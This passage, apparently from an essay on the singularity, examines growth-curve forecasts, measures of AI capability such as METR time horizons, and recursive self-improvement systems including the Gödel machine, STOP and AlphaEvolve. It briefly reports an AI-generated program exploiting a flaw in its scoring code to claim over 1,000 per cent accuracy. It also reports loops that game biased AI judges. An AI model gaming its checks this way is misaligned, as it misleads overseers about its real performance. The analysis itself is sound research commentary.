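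AI could change both facts. In a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that it might restore the broken link by turning money into researchers. Rich societies don't use their wealth to raise more children who could become scientists, but a company with AI systems able to do research could buy chips and run more copies. Wealth would again produce more inventors, whose ideas would produce more wealth, without a twenty-year wait for each new generation.

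Growth theory gives the suggestion some support. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson noted that the growth of world output has sped up greatly over ten thousand years, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. The theory explains both trends. Over most of history, rising output led to more labour as well as more capital and technology, until falling birth rates broke the link between output and labour. If AI can do the work of people, rising output can again lead to more labour. Whether growth would then accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and we cannot work that out for AI research from the history of population.

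### Milestones that get closer together

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress speeds up because each stage provides better tools for making the next. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the date comes mostly from extending hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. By 2045, he expected the machine intelligence created each year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

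Kurzweil's date of 2045 is the year in which a projected curve reaches a threshold he chose. Any curve that grows without limit reaches such a threshold eventually, and the date depends on where the threshold is set. If computing capacity doubled every year, lowering the threshold from a billion to a million would bring the singularity forward by about ten years. Kurzweil expected double-exponential growth, which stays finite at every date, so he was not predicting a true infinity.

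The book also charts major events in the history of life and technology, plotting each against the time until the next. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted an equation to one of these series, 27 milestones from the Milky Way to the internet compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis. He divided one year by each gap to get a rate of change, and found that the rate in year t was very close to 2.054/(2029 − t), which becomes infinite in 2029. The curve accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation. A list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same equation, with the rate becoming infinite in 2027.

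Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other and used entirely different sources. Only one event appears on both lists with roughly the same name and date. Korotayev, who had at first doubted the exercise, took the agreement between their results as a sign of a real law of acceleration covering four billion years.

A simpler explanation is that people usually know more about recent history and divide it more finely, so two independent lists could easily share the same spacing. A rate of 2 divided by the time remaining means that each milestone is half as far from the blow-up date as the one before. A historian in 1500 might list important events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years earlier. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, so the same hyperbola fits perfectly and goes to infinity in 1500. A historian who chose events the same way in 1900 would get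 a singularity in 1900.

Panov's calculation fits this explanation. He first presented his results in November 2003, and his list gave a singularity in 2004. Korotayev used a different method on nearly the same events and got a date 23 years later. The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the rates span about eight powers of ten and large errors hardly show. For example, the equation predicts a gap of about 102 million years after the first mammals, which appeared 210 million years ago, but the gap in Modis's list is 71 million years. History may still have accelerated, and the population figures are better evidence that it did, because they don't depend on anyone's selection of events.

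Korotayev did not expect a singularity in 2029 in any case. World population had stopped following a hyperbola in the early 1970s, half a century before the predicted infinity, and he thought technological change had begun to slow in the same way. He read the blow-up date as roughly the point where acceleration turns into deceleration. Modis had reached a similar conclusion in 2002, when he fitted an S-curve to his milestones and judged that the rate of change was already at about its maximum. But it is hard to tell from data before the midpoint of an S-curve where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

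### A date from five measures of AI

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Cam Pedersen (2026) applied the hyperbola to AI and got 18 July 2034. The post is a joke with a countdown clock, but Pedersen explains the method more openly than many serious forecasters do. He used five measures: scores on the MMLU exam for language models, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the intervals between major releases, the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

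Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each measure and looked for the blow-up date that gave the best fit. Four of the measures had no such date, because the fit kept improving as he moved the singularity further into the future. A straight line described them at least as well. The date of 2034 therefore came entirely from the count of papers. When a reader found mistakes in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date did not change. He concluded that machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was growing hyperbolically.

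Even that conclusion is too strong, because he compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. He had ruled out an exponential at the start because it never reaches infinity, which assumes the answer. An exponential also bends upwards, and a hyperbola can look like it over a short stretch. If a quantity doubles every two years, the hyperbola that best matches its bend goes to infinity about six years after the middle of the measurements, although the quantity itself never does. That date keeps moving later as new data arrive. Anyone who reports a singularity date from a fitted hyperbola should therefore check whether an exponential fits as well, and whether the date stays the same when later data are added.

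### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of the mechanism that would cause a singularity instead of extending a single curve. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year, at which an economy doubles in less than four years. Fast progress in computing is not enough to cause this, because most goods also need labour, energy and materials. If computers and software can easily replace those other inputs, growth accelerates as production shifts towards them. Otherwise, the slowly improving inputs limit growth, and computing eventually makes little difference.

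He derived seven tests from this idea and applied them mainly to American data up to about 2012. Five were negative:

- Consumers were not shifting their spending towards the industries with the fastest productivity growth.
- Productivity growth was not accelerating.
- The price of capital goods was not falling faster relative to wages. It fell by 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and by only 0.5 per cent a year after 2000.
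- The stock of capital was not growing faster than output.
- Wage growth had slowed, from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent.

The two positive tests concerned the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and the share of information technology in the capital stock, both of which were rising slowly. In his model, growth takes off once capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the fastest recent trend, about half a percentage point a year, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. The second test put the singularity more than a century away.

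These tests are more informative than a fitted hyperbola because each could have contradicted the theory in a specific way. They are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2012. The hundred-year estimate is much weaker because it extends a straight line to date an event that is supposed to involve acceleration. The slope of that line also depends on the period chosen, since capital's share was flat or falling over much of the half-century before 2000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites both Nordhaus's answer and a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who, with great uncertainty, gave even odds that AI would speed up growth about tenfold by the end of this century.

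More recent theory also suggests that how easily capital can replace labour today may be the wrong thing to measure. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data, data make capital more productive, and capital produces more output and more data. Data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite in finite time. Nordhaus had to assume from the start that capital can readily replace labour across the economy, whereas in this model the replacement becomes easier as data accumulate. An economy could therefore fail his substitution tests for years and still be on the way to passing them.

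## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can run away

The growth equations describe how fast A rises but don't define A. Population and output can be measured in people and dollars, but intelligence has no such unit, and Ord identifies two difficulties in giving it one. The first is that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Most of them measure it by scores on many different tests, but the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that it is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so capability counts only in relation to the data and computing that went into it. The second is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would give only their order. A growth curve needs numbers, and many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking.

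### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

The problem appears even in chess, which has a clear measure of success. Players and programs have Elo ratings, named after their designer, Arpad Elo. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player has about 1,500 points and a national-level player more than 2,000. The difference between two ratings gives the odds. On the usual version of the scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one.

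*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traced chess programs from 1957, when they played like novices, to 2019, when the best had an Elo rating of 3,547. They gained 37.6 points a year on average, which multiplied their odds of beating any fixed opponent by about 1.24 each year. Measured in odds, their strength grew exponentially, doubling about every three years. Progress looks linear in Elo ratings, and people sometimes cite computer chess as a field where exponentially better hardware brought only steady gains. Ord points out that the odds are the more fundamental quantity, because an Elo rating is just the logarithm of a player's strength, with some constants added to match an older ranking system.

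The choice of scale also affects whether returns seem to diminish. In the same history, ten times as much computing power went with a gain of 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning a game by only four, so returns look diminishing. But the odds of winning two games in a row rather than losing both are the square of the odds for one game. On that measure, the same programs and games show increasing returns, because the odds are multiplied by 16 for ten times the computing power.

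Walsh's second "mathematical quibble" about the singularity is that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He set the problem aside by assuming that some "appropriate and reasonable scale" exists. Chess has at least two reasonable scales, which give different results.

The objection is strong against the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially, but it doesn't work against a true blow-up. If A passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm, only more slowly. The earlier equations, dA/dt = A² and dA/dt = e^A, are an example. The quantity in the second is the natural logarithm of the quantity in the first, so the equations describe the same process on two scales and blow up on the same date.

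By contrast, whether growth that stays finite counts as super-exponential depends on the scale. A double exponential becomes an exponential when one takes its logarithm, and a straight line when one takes the logarithm again. The growth exponent p also changes with the scale. If p is 2, measuring the square of A instead of A lowers it to 1.5, and measuring the square root raises it to 3. A published value of p therefore means little unless one knows what the researchers measured, although raising A to a positive power never moves p from one side of 1 to the other.

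### When only the scale becomes infinite

Ord's reply covers pairs of measures that can only go to infinity together, but in other pairs one measure can go to infinity while the other stays finite. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, and a similar measure for an AI system is the average number of tasks per failure. Suppose that a system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and that the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This is an exact hyperbola, with a growth exponent of 2, and someone who fitted one to the early data would predict the date of the singularity correctly. The singularity would mean only that the system's reliability had reached 100 per cent.

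Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity. When Karl Schwarzschild published his description of a black hole in 1916, the mathematics had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates he had used, though no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre.

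The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had used chess to make a similar point in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He gave perfect play a score of 1 and imagined programs whose score I rises steadily towards it. The transformed score 1/(1 − I) ranks the programs in the same order but goes to infinity as they approach perfection. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, since a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only a tiny bit more intelligent. He also allowed that among near-perfect rivals a tiny lead might decide who survives.

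Small gains in reliability can matter a lot when an agent is already nearly perfect. If a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of its projects. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent of them. The time between failures is a good guide to this kind of usefulness, but an infinite time between failures would not mean unlimited intelligence.

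### The time horizon

The same caution applies to the best-known measure of general progress in AI, the time horizon developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it by the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then has the AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a falling S-shaped curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the system's 50 per cent time horizon.

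METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks near that length it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human timings come from people new to the project, so they are closer to a freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the work.

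The measurements are also rough. A January 2026 note from METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. As models began to complete nearly all the tasks, the results depended more on METR's method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older models. From May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November it added much longer tasks.

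A model's horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks, partly because the models process images poorly. The January note put one model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons that two AI companies had measured on their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

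The time horizon could still become infinite, and fairly soon on some forecasts. Suppose a system can do any task a human expert can do, however long the task. Its success rate would never fall to 50 per cent, so its time horizon would be infinite. The January note accepts this as a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, which means that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Anyone who expects AGI by 2035 therefore expects a singularity in the time horizon by then, even if AI progress never speeds up. Forecasts depend heavily on how sharply the curve will bend. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing the single parameter for this can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

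According to Ord, an infinite horizon would mean only that the system does the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they are. It might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or creative work. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing.

An agent can have an infinite 50 per cent horizon without being perfectly reliable. Ord's reading, that an infinite horizon means the agent never fails, fits the model he explored in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In that model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, counted in human working time, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by the length of its 50 per cent horizon. But an agent that completed 60 per cent of tasks at every length would also have an infinite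 50 per cent horizon, and no 80 per cent horizon. Measuring 99 per cent reliability would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2 per cent of them were broken, a perfect system would score 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

### Speed, efficiency and quality

An AI system can improve in speed, by finishing the same work sooner; in efficiency, by using less computing for it; or in quality of thought, by doing work it could not do before. A gain in efficiency lets a company run more copies of the system on the same chips.

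Under METR's rules for what counts as a long task, a thousand separate mathematics problems that take an hour each do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an AI system, could finish them all in an hour. Debugging a complicated program is different because each repair reveals the next fault. More copies are little help there, but a faster system would finish sooner. Neither speed nor copies will solve the problem if the system cannot understand the fault at all.

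Many recent models of an intelligence explosion concern efficiency. In these models, AI labour equals the stock of computing multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI software uses it. If A runs away, the number of artificial researchers does too, but each is only as intelligent as before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He considers it a reasonable lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody using such a model has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

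Walsh doubts that speed can substitute for quality of thought. Adapting a remark of Vinge's, he argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter agrees that people are more intelligent than dogs without thinking faster. But a program that already plays chess plays better on faster hardware, because it can look further ahead. Each additional move it looks ahead, counting each player's move separately, adds about 200 points to its rating. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the strength of the programs studied.

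So how much speed improves quality depends on the task. Hutter notes that many algorithms give better answers with more computing, and that some reach the best possible answer on well-defined search problems, but that on realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of it. A system can also make many attempts and keep the one that works, if there is a way to identify it. Ord thinks that on work without a clear test of success, systems built and trained by current methods might stay below the human level even with unlimited computing.

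### Inside and outside an accelerating computer

Hutter took the question of speed to its limit by imagining a society of simulated human minds in a virtual world. The power of the computer running it grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a definite date. The simulated minds are the insiders, and the ordinary people watching them are the outsiders.

If the extra power speeds up the whole virtual world evenly, the insiders notice no change within it, because their thoughts and their surroundings accelerate together. If they can see out, the real world seems to slow down and finally stop. The people in it look slower to them, "but not dumber". An endless future for the insiders fits into a finite time outside.

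Suppose the insiders start at human speed and their speed becomes infinite after one year on the outsiders' clock. Half a minute before the end, they are running a million times as fast as the outsiders but have lived through only about 14 years. The rest of their future, which is endless for them, fits into that last half minute, so they would never record a singularity. In Solomonoff's series, for example, the doublings get shorter only by the outsiders' clock, while the insiders always count two years of work per doubling. Replacing A with its logarithm cannot remove a blow-up, but changing the clock can, because a process that is hyperbolic on one clock can be exponential on another.

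At first the outsiders see more, because they can record the virtual world and replay it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment can't keep up, and what they still detect may look like noise, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. Hutter concluded that they would witness a speed explosion but lose the ability to recognise an intelligence explosion. If the computer's power were used to add minds instead of speeding them up, no individual would become more intelligent either. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear sign that decisions improve when more individuals are involved. He asked in what sense an intelligence explosion would have happened if neither group experienced one.

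His argument depends on a world almost completely cut off from the outside. But AI systems doing research in a laboratory act on the same world as everyone else, and outsiders can measure the results without following the reasoning. For example, they can see whether the next model arrives in a month instead of a year, and whether it solves problems the last one could not.

Contact with the outside would also make the acceleration obvious to the insiders. Hutter separately considered minds that speed up while their environment does not. They get more time to think about each observation but fewer observations per hour of thought. Their decisions should improve, though possibly only up to a limit set by the lack of new information. Researchers running a thousand times as fast as people would do a year of thinking in less than nine hours of laboratory time, but they would experience a month-long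 experiment as an 83-year wait.

### Many abilities and no single order

All these measures rank AI systems in a single order. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on superintelligence, seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension along which all intelligent agents can be ranked, although neither discusses intelligence at length in his books. If one system writes better code and another chooses better experiments, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each skill gets. The same weights also affect how quickly the overall score rises over time.

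Current AI systems are uneven in just this way. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model completed software tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), included more open-ended research tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks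 from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities.

However, the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion requires growth only in the abilities that AI research uses, so it does not need a single scale of intelligence. Good's original argument relied only on the fact that designing machines is one intellectual activity among others. A could therefore stand for the ability to advance AI, measured by how much progress a system makes in a month with a given stock of chips. A system could score very highly on this measure even if it could not do unrelated tasks such as making coffee.

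This reply answers Müller's objection, but AI research itself requires a mixture of abilities, and the ones that lag are choosing what to measure and designing useful tests. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If progress depends on the weakest of the necessary abilities, A will rise only as fast as that ability does.

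The reply also supports only part of what advocates of the singularity expect. A runaway in AI research ability would bring superhuman ability in medicine, politics or war only if those abilities rose with it. Chalmers relied on such a link in *The Singularity* (2010). According to Hutter's summary, he avoided defining intelligence by arguing that many mental capacities are correlated with it, and that if those capacities explode, intelligence may too.

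METR's comparisons between fields give the link some support. Horizons differ enormously between fields but have followed similar exponential trends. A field where the horizon is 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, or three years if each doubling takes six months. These comparisons rely on benchmarks, which need answers that somebody can score. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, the agents did substantially worse.

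## Recursive self-improvement as a computational process

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, keeps notes on its mistakes and so fixes more bugs each week. It is getting better at its task. If it also rewrites its instructions for choosing what to note, and its later notes help more than its earlier ones, it is getting better at improving. Only this second kind of progress can compound as the growth equations assume.

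### Getting better and getting better at improving

People define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Ord includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build an entirely new AI. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of work on robots, calls a loop recursive only if it changes the improvement process itself, and found few systems that do this. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies apply the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, and others only when AI does so without human help.

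A rising score does not show whether a system has become better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, use "improver" to mean the part of a system that proposes changes. Suppose an improver adds five points to a system's score in one round and eight in the next. The improver may have become better, or the system may have reached a point where gains come more easily. More data from the same run cannot show which happened, because the improver and the system it works on change together.

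In a swap test, researchers make two copies of one starting system and let the old improver work on one and the new improver on the other, with the same budget. They then compare the two copies on tasks that neither improver used. If the new improver's copy does better, the improver has improved. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several rounds and find a growing advantage.

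### What changes, and whose self it is

A self-improvement loop can most easily change the text and code around a model: its prompt, stored notes, tools and scaffold. It can also change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. Finally, it can change the training process (the code, data and settings that produce the weights) and the chips everything runs on. Generation times are shortest for scaffolds and longest for chips.

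When a company uses one model to help build the next, the old model's weights do not change, and the new model has different weights and often a different design. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is in such a case. The best answer seems to be the whole research operation, including its staff, code, data, models and chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes a loop that can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

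This definition is reasonable but broad. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have used older models to write code for newer ones for years. Assessing a claim of self-improvement therefore requires knowing how much of the work people still do. *CARE* (2026) describes a scale that runs from people reviewing every change, to people only overseeing the loop and deciding what to deploy, to no human involvement.

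### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a program that people would write and that would then take over its own development. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he required it to expand its capacity to improve as well as its skill at tasks. This was a goal for designers, and he did not explain how the program could know that a rewrite would help.

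Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed that a program should rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with a program for acting in the world, which may be mediocre, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, a formula for how well things are going.

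The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds a valid proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that a cautious program of this kind would not grab the first small gain and miss a larger one. The program compares each rewrite with leaving its code alone, which includes continuing to search and perhaps finding something better later, so it accepts a rewrite only if that beats waiting. The result holds relative to the program's axioms and utility function, and the program must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful.

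The Gödel machine may rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, which rules out most of what AI engineers do. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool, for example, might help it or confuse it, depending on how its model was trained, and no known set of axioms can be used to prove which will happen. The Gödel machine remained a theoretical design, so it has no benchmark scores, and its practical successors dropped the proof requirement.

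### Replacing the proof with a test

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Because the seed improver is also code, and can be scored on how well it improves other code, Zelikman and colleagues ran it on its own code. They used the result as the improver for the next round and repeated the process.

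The main task was to recover a hidden rule from examples containing errors. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score over five runs started at about 61 per cent and rose over the first three rounds. It fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible changes but implemented them badly, and only 12 per cent of its runs improved the score by at least 3 per cent.

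Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth round on five new kinds of problem. On a standard logic puzzle, it raised the score to 75 per cent, while the seed improver reached 21 per cent from the same starting point. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it scored 22.1 and the seed improver scored 20.6. Chen and colleagues count this work as a genuine swap test with a mixed result. Zelikman and colleagues did not call the process full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

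*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that also edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of every working version. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then gives the copy a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

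After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the original. Its score on a second benchmark, Polyglot, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had given itself better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose between them. Two of the best version's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would not have produced it.

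The language model and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that letting the improver change helped, but the comparison isn't a swap test, because the agents being improved soon differed between the two runs. The full system was still improving within its 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues left open whether it would keep improving in a longer run.

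The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of thirty percentage points appears too large to be luck alone. Chen and colleagues calculated what happens when a loop tries changes that do nothing and keeps whichever version scores highest. With 99 useless changes and independent random errors, the loop accepts about four of them and shows an apparent gain of 2.5 times the typical error in a score. For an agent that solves 20 per cent of 200 tasks, the typical error is about three percentage points, so 80 useless changes would produce an apparent gain of about seven points.

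A version's current score is also an imperfect guide to how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore chooses parents by estimating their descendants' performance. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from limited trials.

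### Programs that speed up training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop in which two versions of the company's Gemini model propose programs, automated tests score them, and a database of the results supplies material for the next proposals. People choose the problem and write the tests.

One of AlphaEvolve's programs made an important matrix calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The calculation therefore took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any speed-up could have saved. Another program recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming chip. By 2026, according to daily.dev, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly on its next generation of chips.

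AlphaEvolve helped improve the software, training and hardware behind its successors. The gains were worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but a 1 per cent cut in training time barely shortens the self-improvement loop. Google DeepMind did not report whether the faster training produced a model better at finding further savings.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a much smaller system in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment, and keeps the change if one fixed measure of quality improves. The agent cannot alter the data or the test. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent.

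The agent was tuning a different, much weaker model, so its own abilities stayed the same. Karpathy expected every leading laboratory to do this on a larger scale, testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ones on larger models. He called the remaining work "just engineering", although his code was 630 lines long and the code for training a leading model is far longer. His method also needs a measure that is efficient to evaluate, and many decisions in AI research have no such measure.

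### Whether the improver has improved

In some later systems, the loop can also change the procedure it uses to make changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents. Being able to edit the improver does not necessarily make it better. When the developers of Hyperagents moved their improved system to new tasks, they moved the improver together with the agent it had been working on, so they could not tell which was responsible for the result.

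Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, most of them from 2026, that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four, including the Self-Taught Optimizer, ran a swap test with equal budgets. In the other three, the later improver outperformed the earlier one.

The clearest of these results comes from MetaRSI, a system from September 2026. Its developers gave the original improver and an updated one the same budget to improve identical copies of a system. The original added 4.9 points on sealed test data, and the updated one added 7.2, nearly 50% more. This is direct evidence that an AI system can get better at improving, but it covers a single step, so it doesn't show whether the improver would keep getting better.

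AIDE²'s developers were more cautious and reported their comparison of improvers as inconclusive. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more complete runs, and the figure was 14 per cent in a random sample that people coded by hand. An unusually good run could therefore account for some of the published gains.

### When a model learns from its own output

Running the loop for longer can also make a system worse. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers takes an unusual but useful form, and its successor learns only from a sample of 1,000 answers. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the sample has that form, in which case the successor never learns it and cannot pass it on. The next generation may lose something else, and each successor also copies mistakes in its training data.

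Real models can sometimes recombine their training data into something that was not in it, but they have the same tendency, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in 2024. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of AI-generated data can prevent larger training sets from improving a model.

An outside check changes this by adding information the model did not have. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains only on the reasoning that led to the correct answer. Software tests and proof checkers can also serve as the check. Without one, language models that try to correct their own reasoning often make it worse, and the gains from a method called Self-Refine level off after a few rounds. A check can select only from what the model produces, so it cannot bring back a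 kind of answer that the model no longer gives. Fresh human data can, and so can an archive of older versions like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

The check itself may be faulty. An early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer's scoring code assumed that answers would be in a particular format. The loop produced a program that used another format, and its reported accuracy exceeded 1,000 per cent. Errors in judgement are harder to notice. If an AI judge scores long answers higher, the loop will make answers longer, and a second judge with the same bias will also score them higher. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge approved more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test did not change.

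*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the quality of the signal that replaces human judgement limits how far a loop can improve. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and states, as a law, "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported." This is misleading unless the test used to check results counts as an import. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the best method known since 1969. The test could be used to confirm that a method was correct, but it did not contain this method, and the people who wrote it did not know the method either.

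Many research decisions have no such test. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a major conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could handle much of the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed instead of starting again.

### Whether a self-improver must represent itself

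In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed a deeper reason why current self-improvement loops level off. They began with a question von Neumann studied in the late 1940s, of how a machine can build another at least as complicated as itself. He thought that below a "critical size" each generation would be simpler than the last, and that above it the process could "become explosive".

His design had a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller. The blueprint describes all three. The machine builds a new machine from the blueprint and then attaches a copy of the blueprint, so the offspring can repeat the process. The offspring can also inherit changes to the blueprint, some of which may be improvements.

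Programs can operate on their own code. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f is the procedure "simulate this program for a limited time, score the result and write a modified version", the theorem guarantees that some program applies f to itself.

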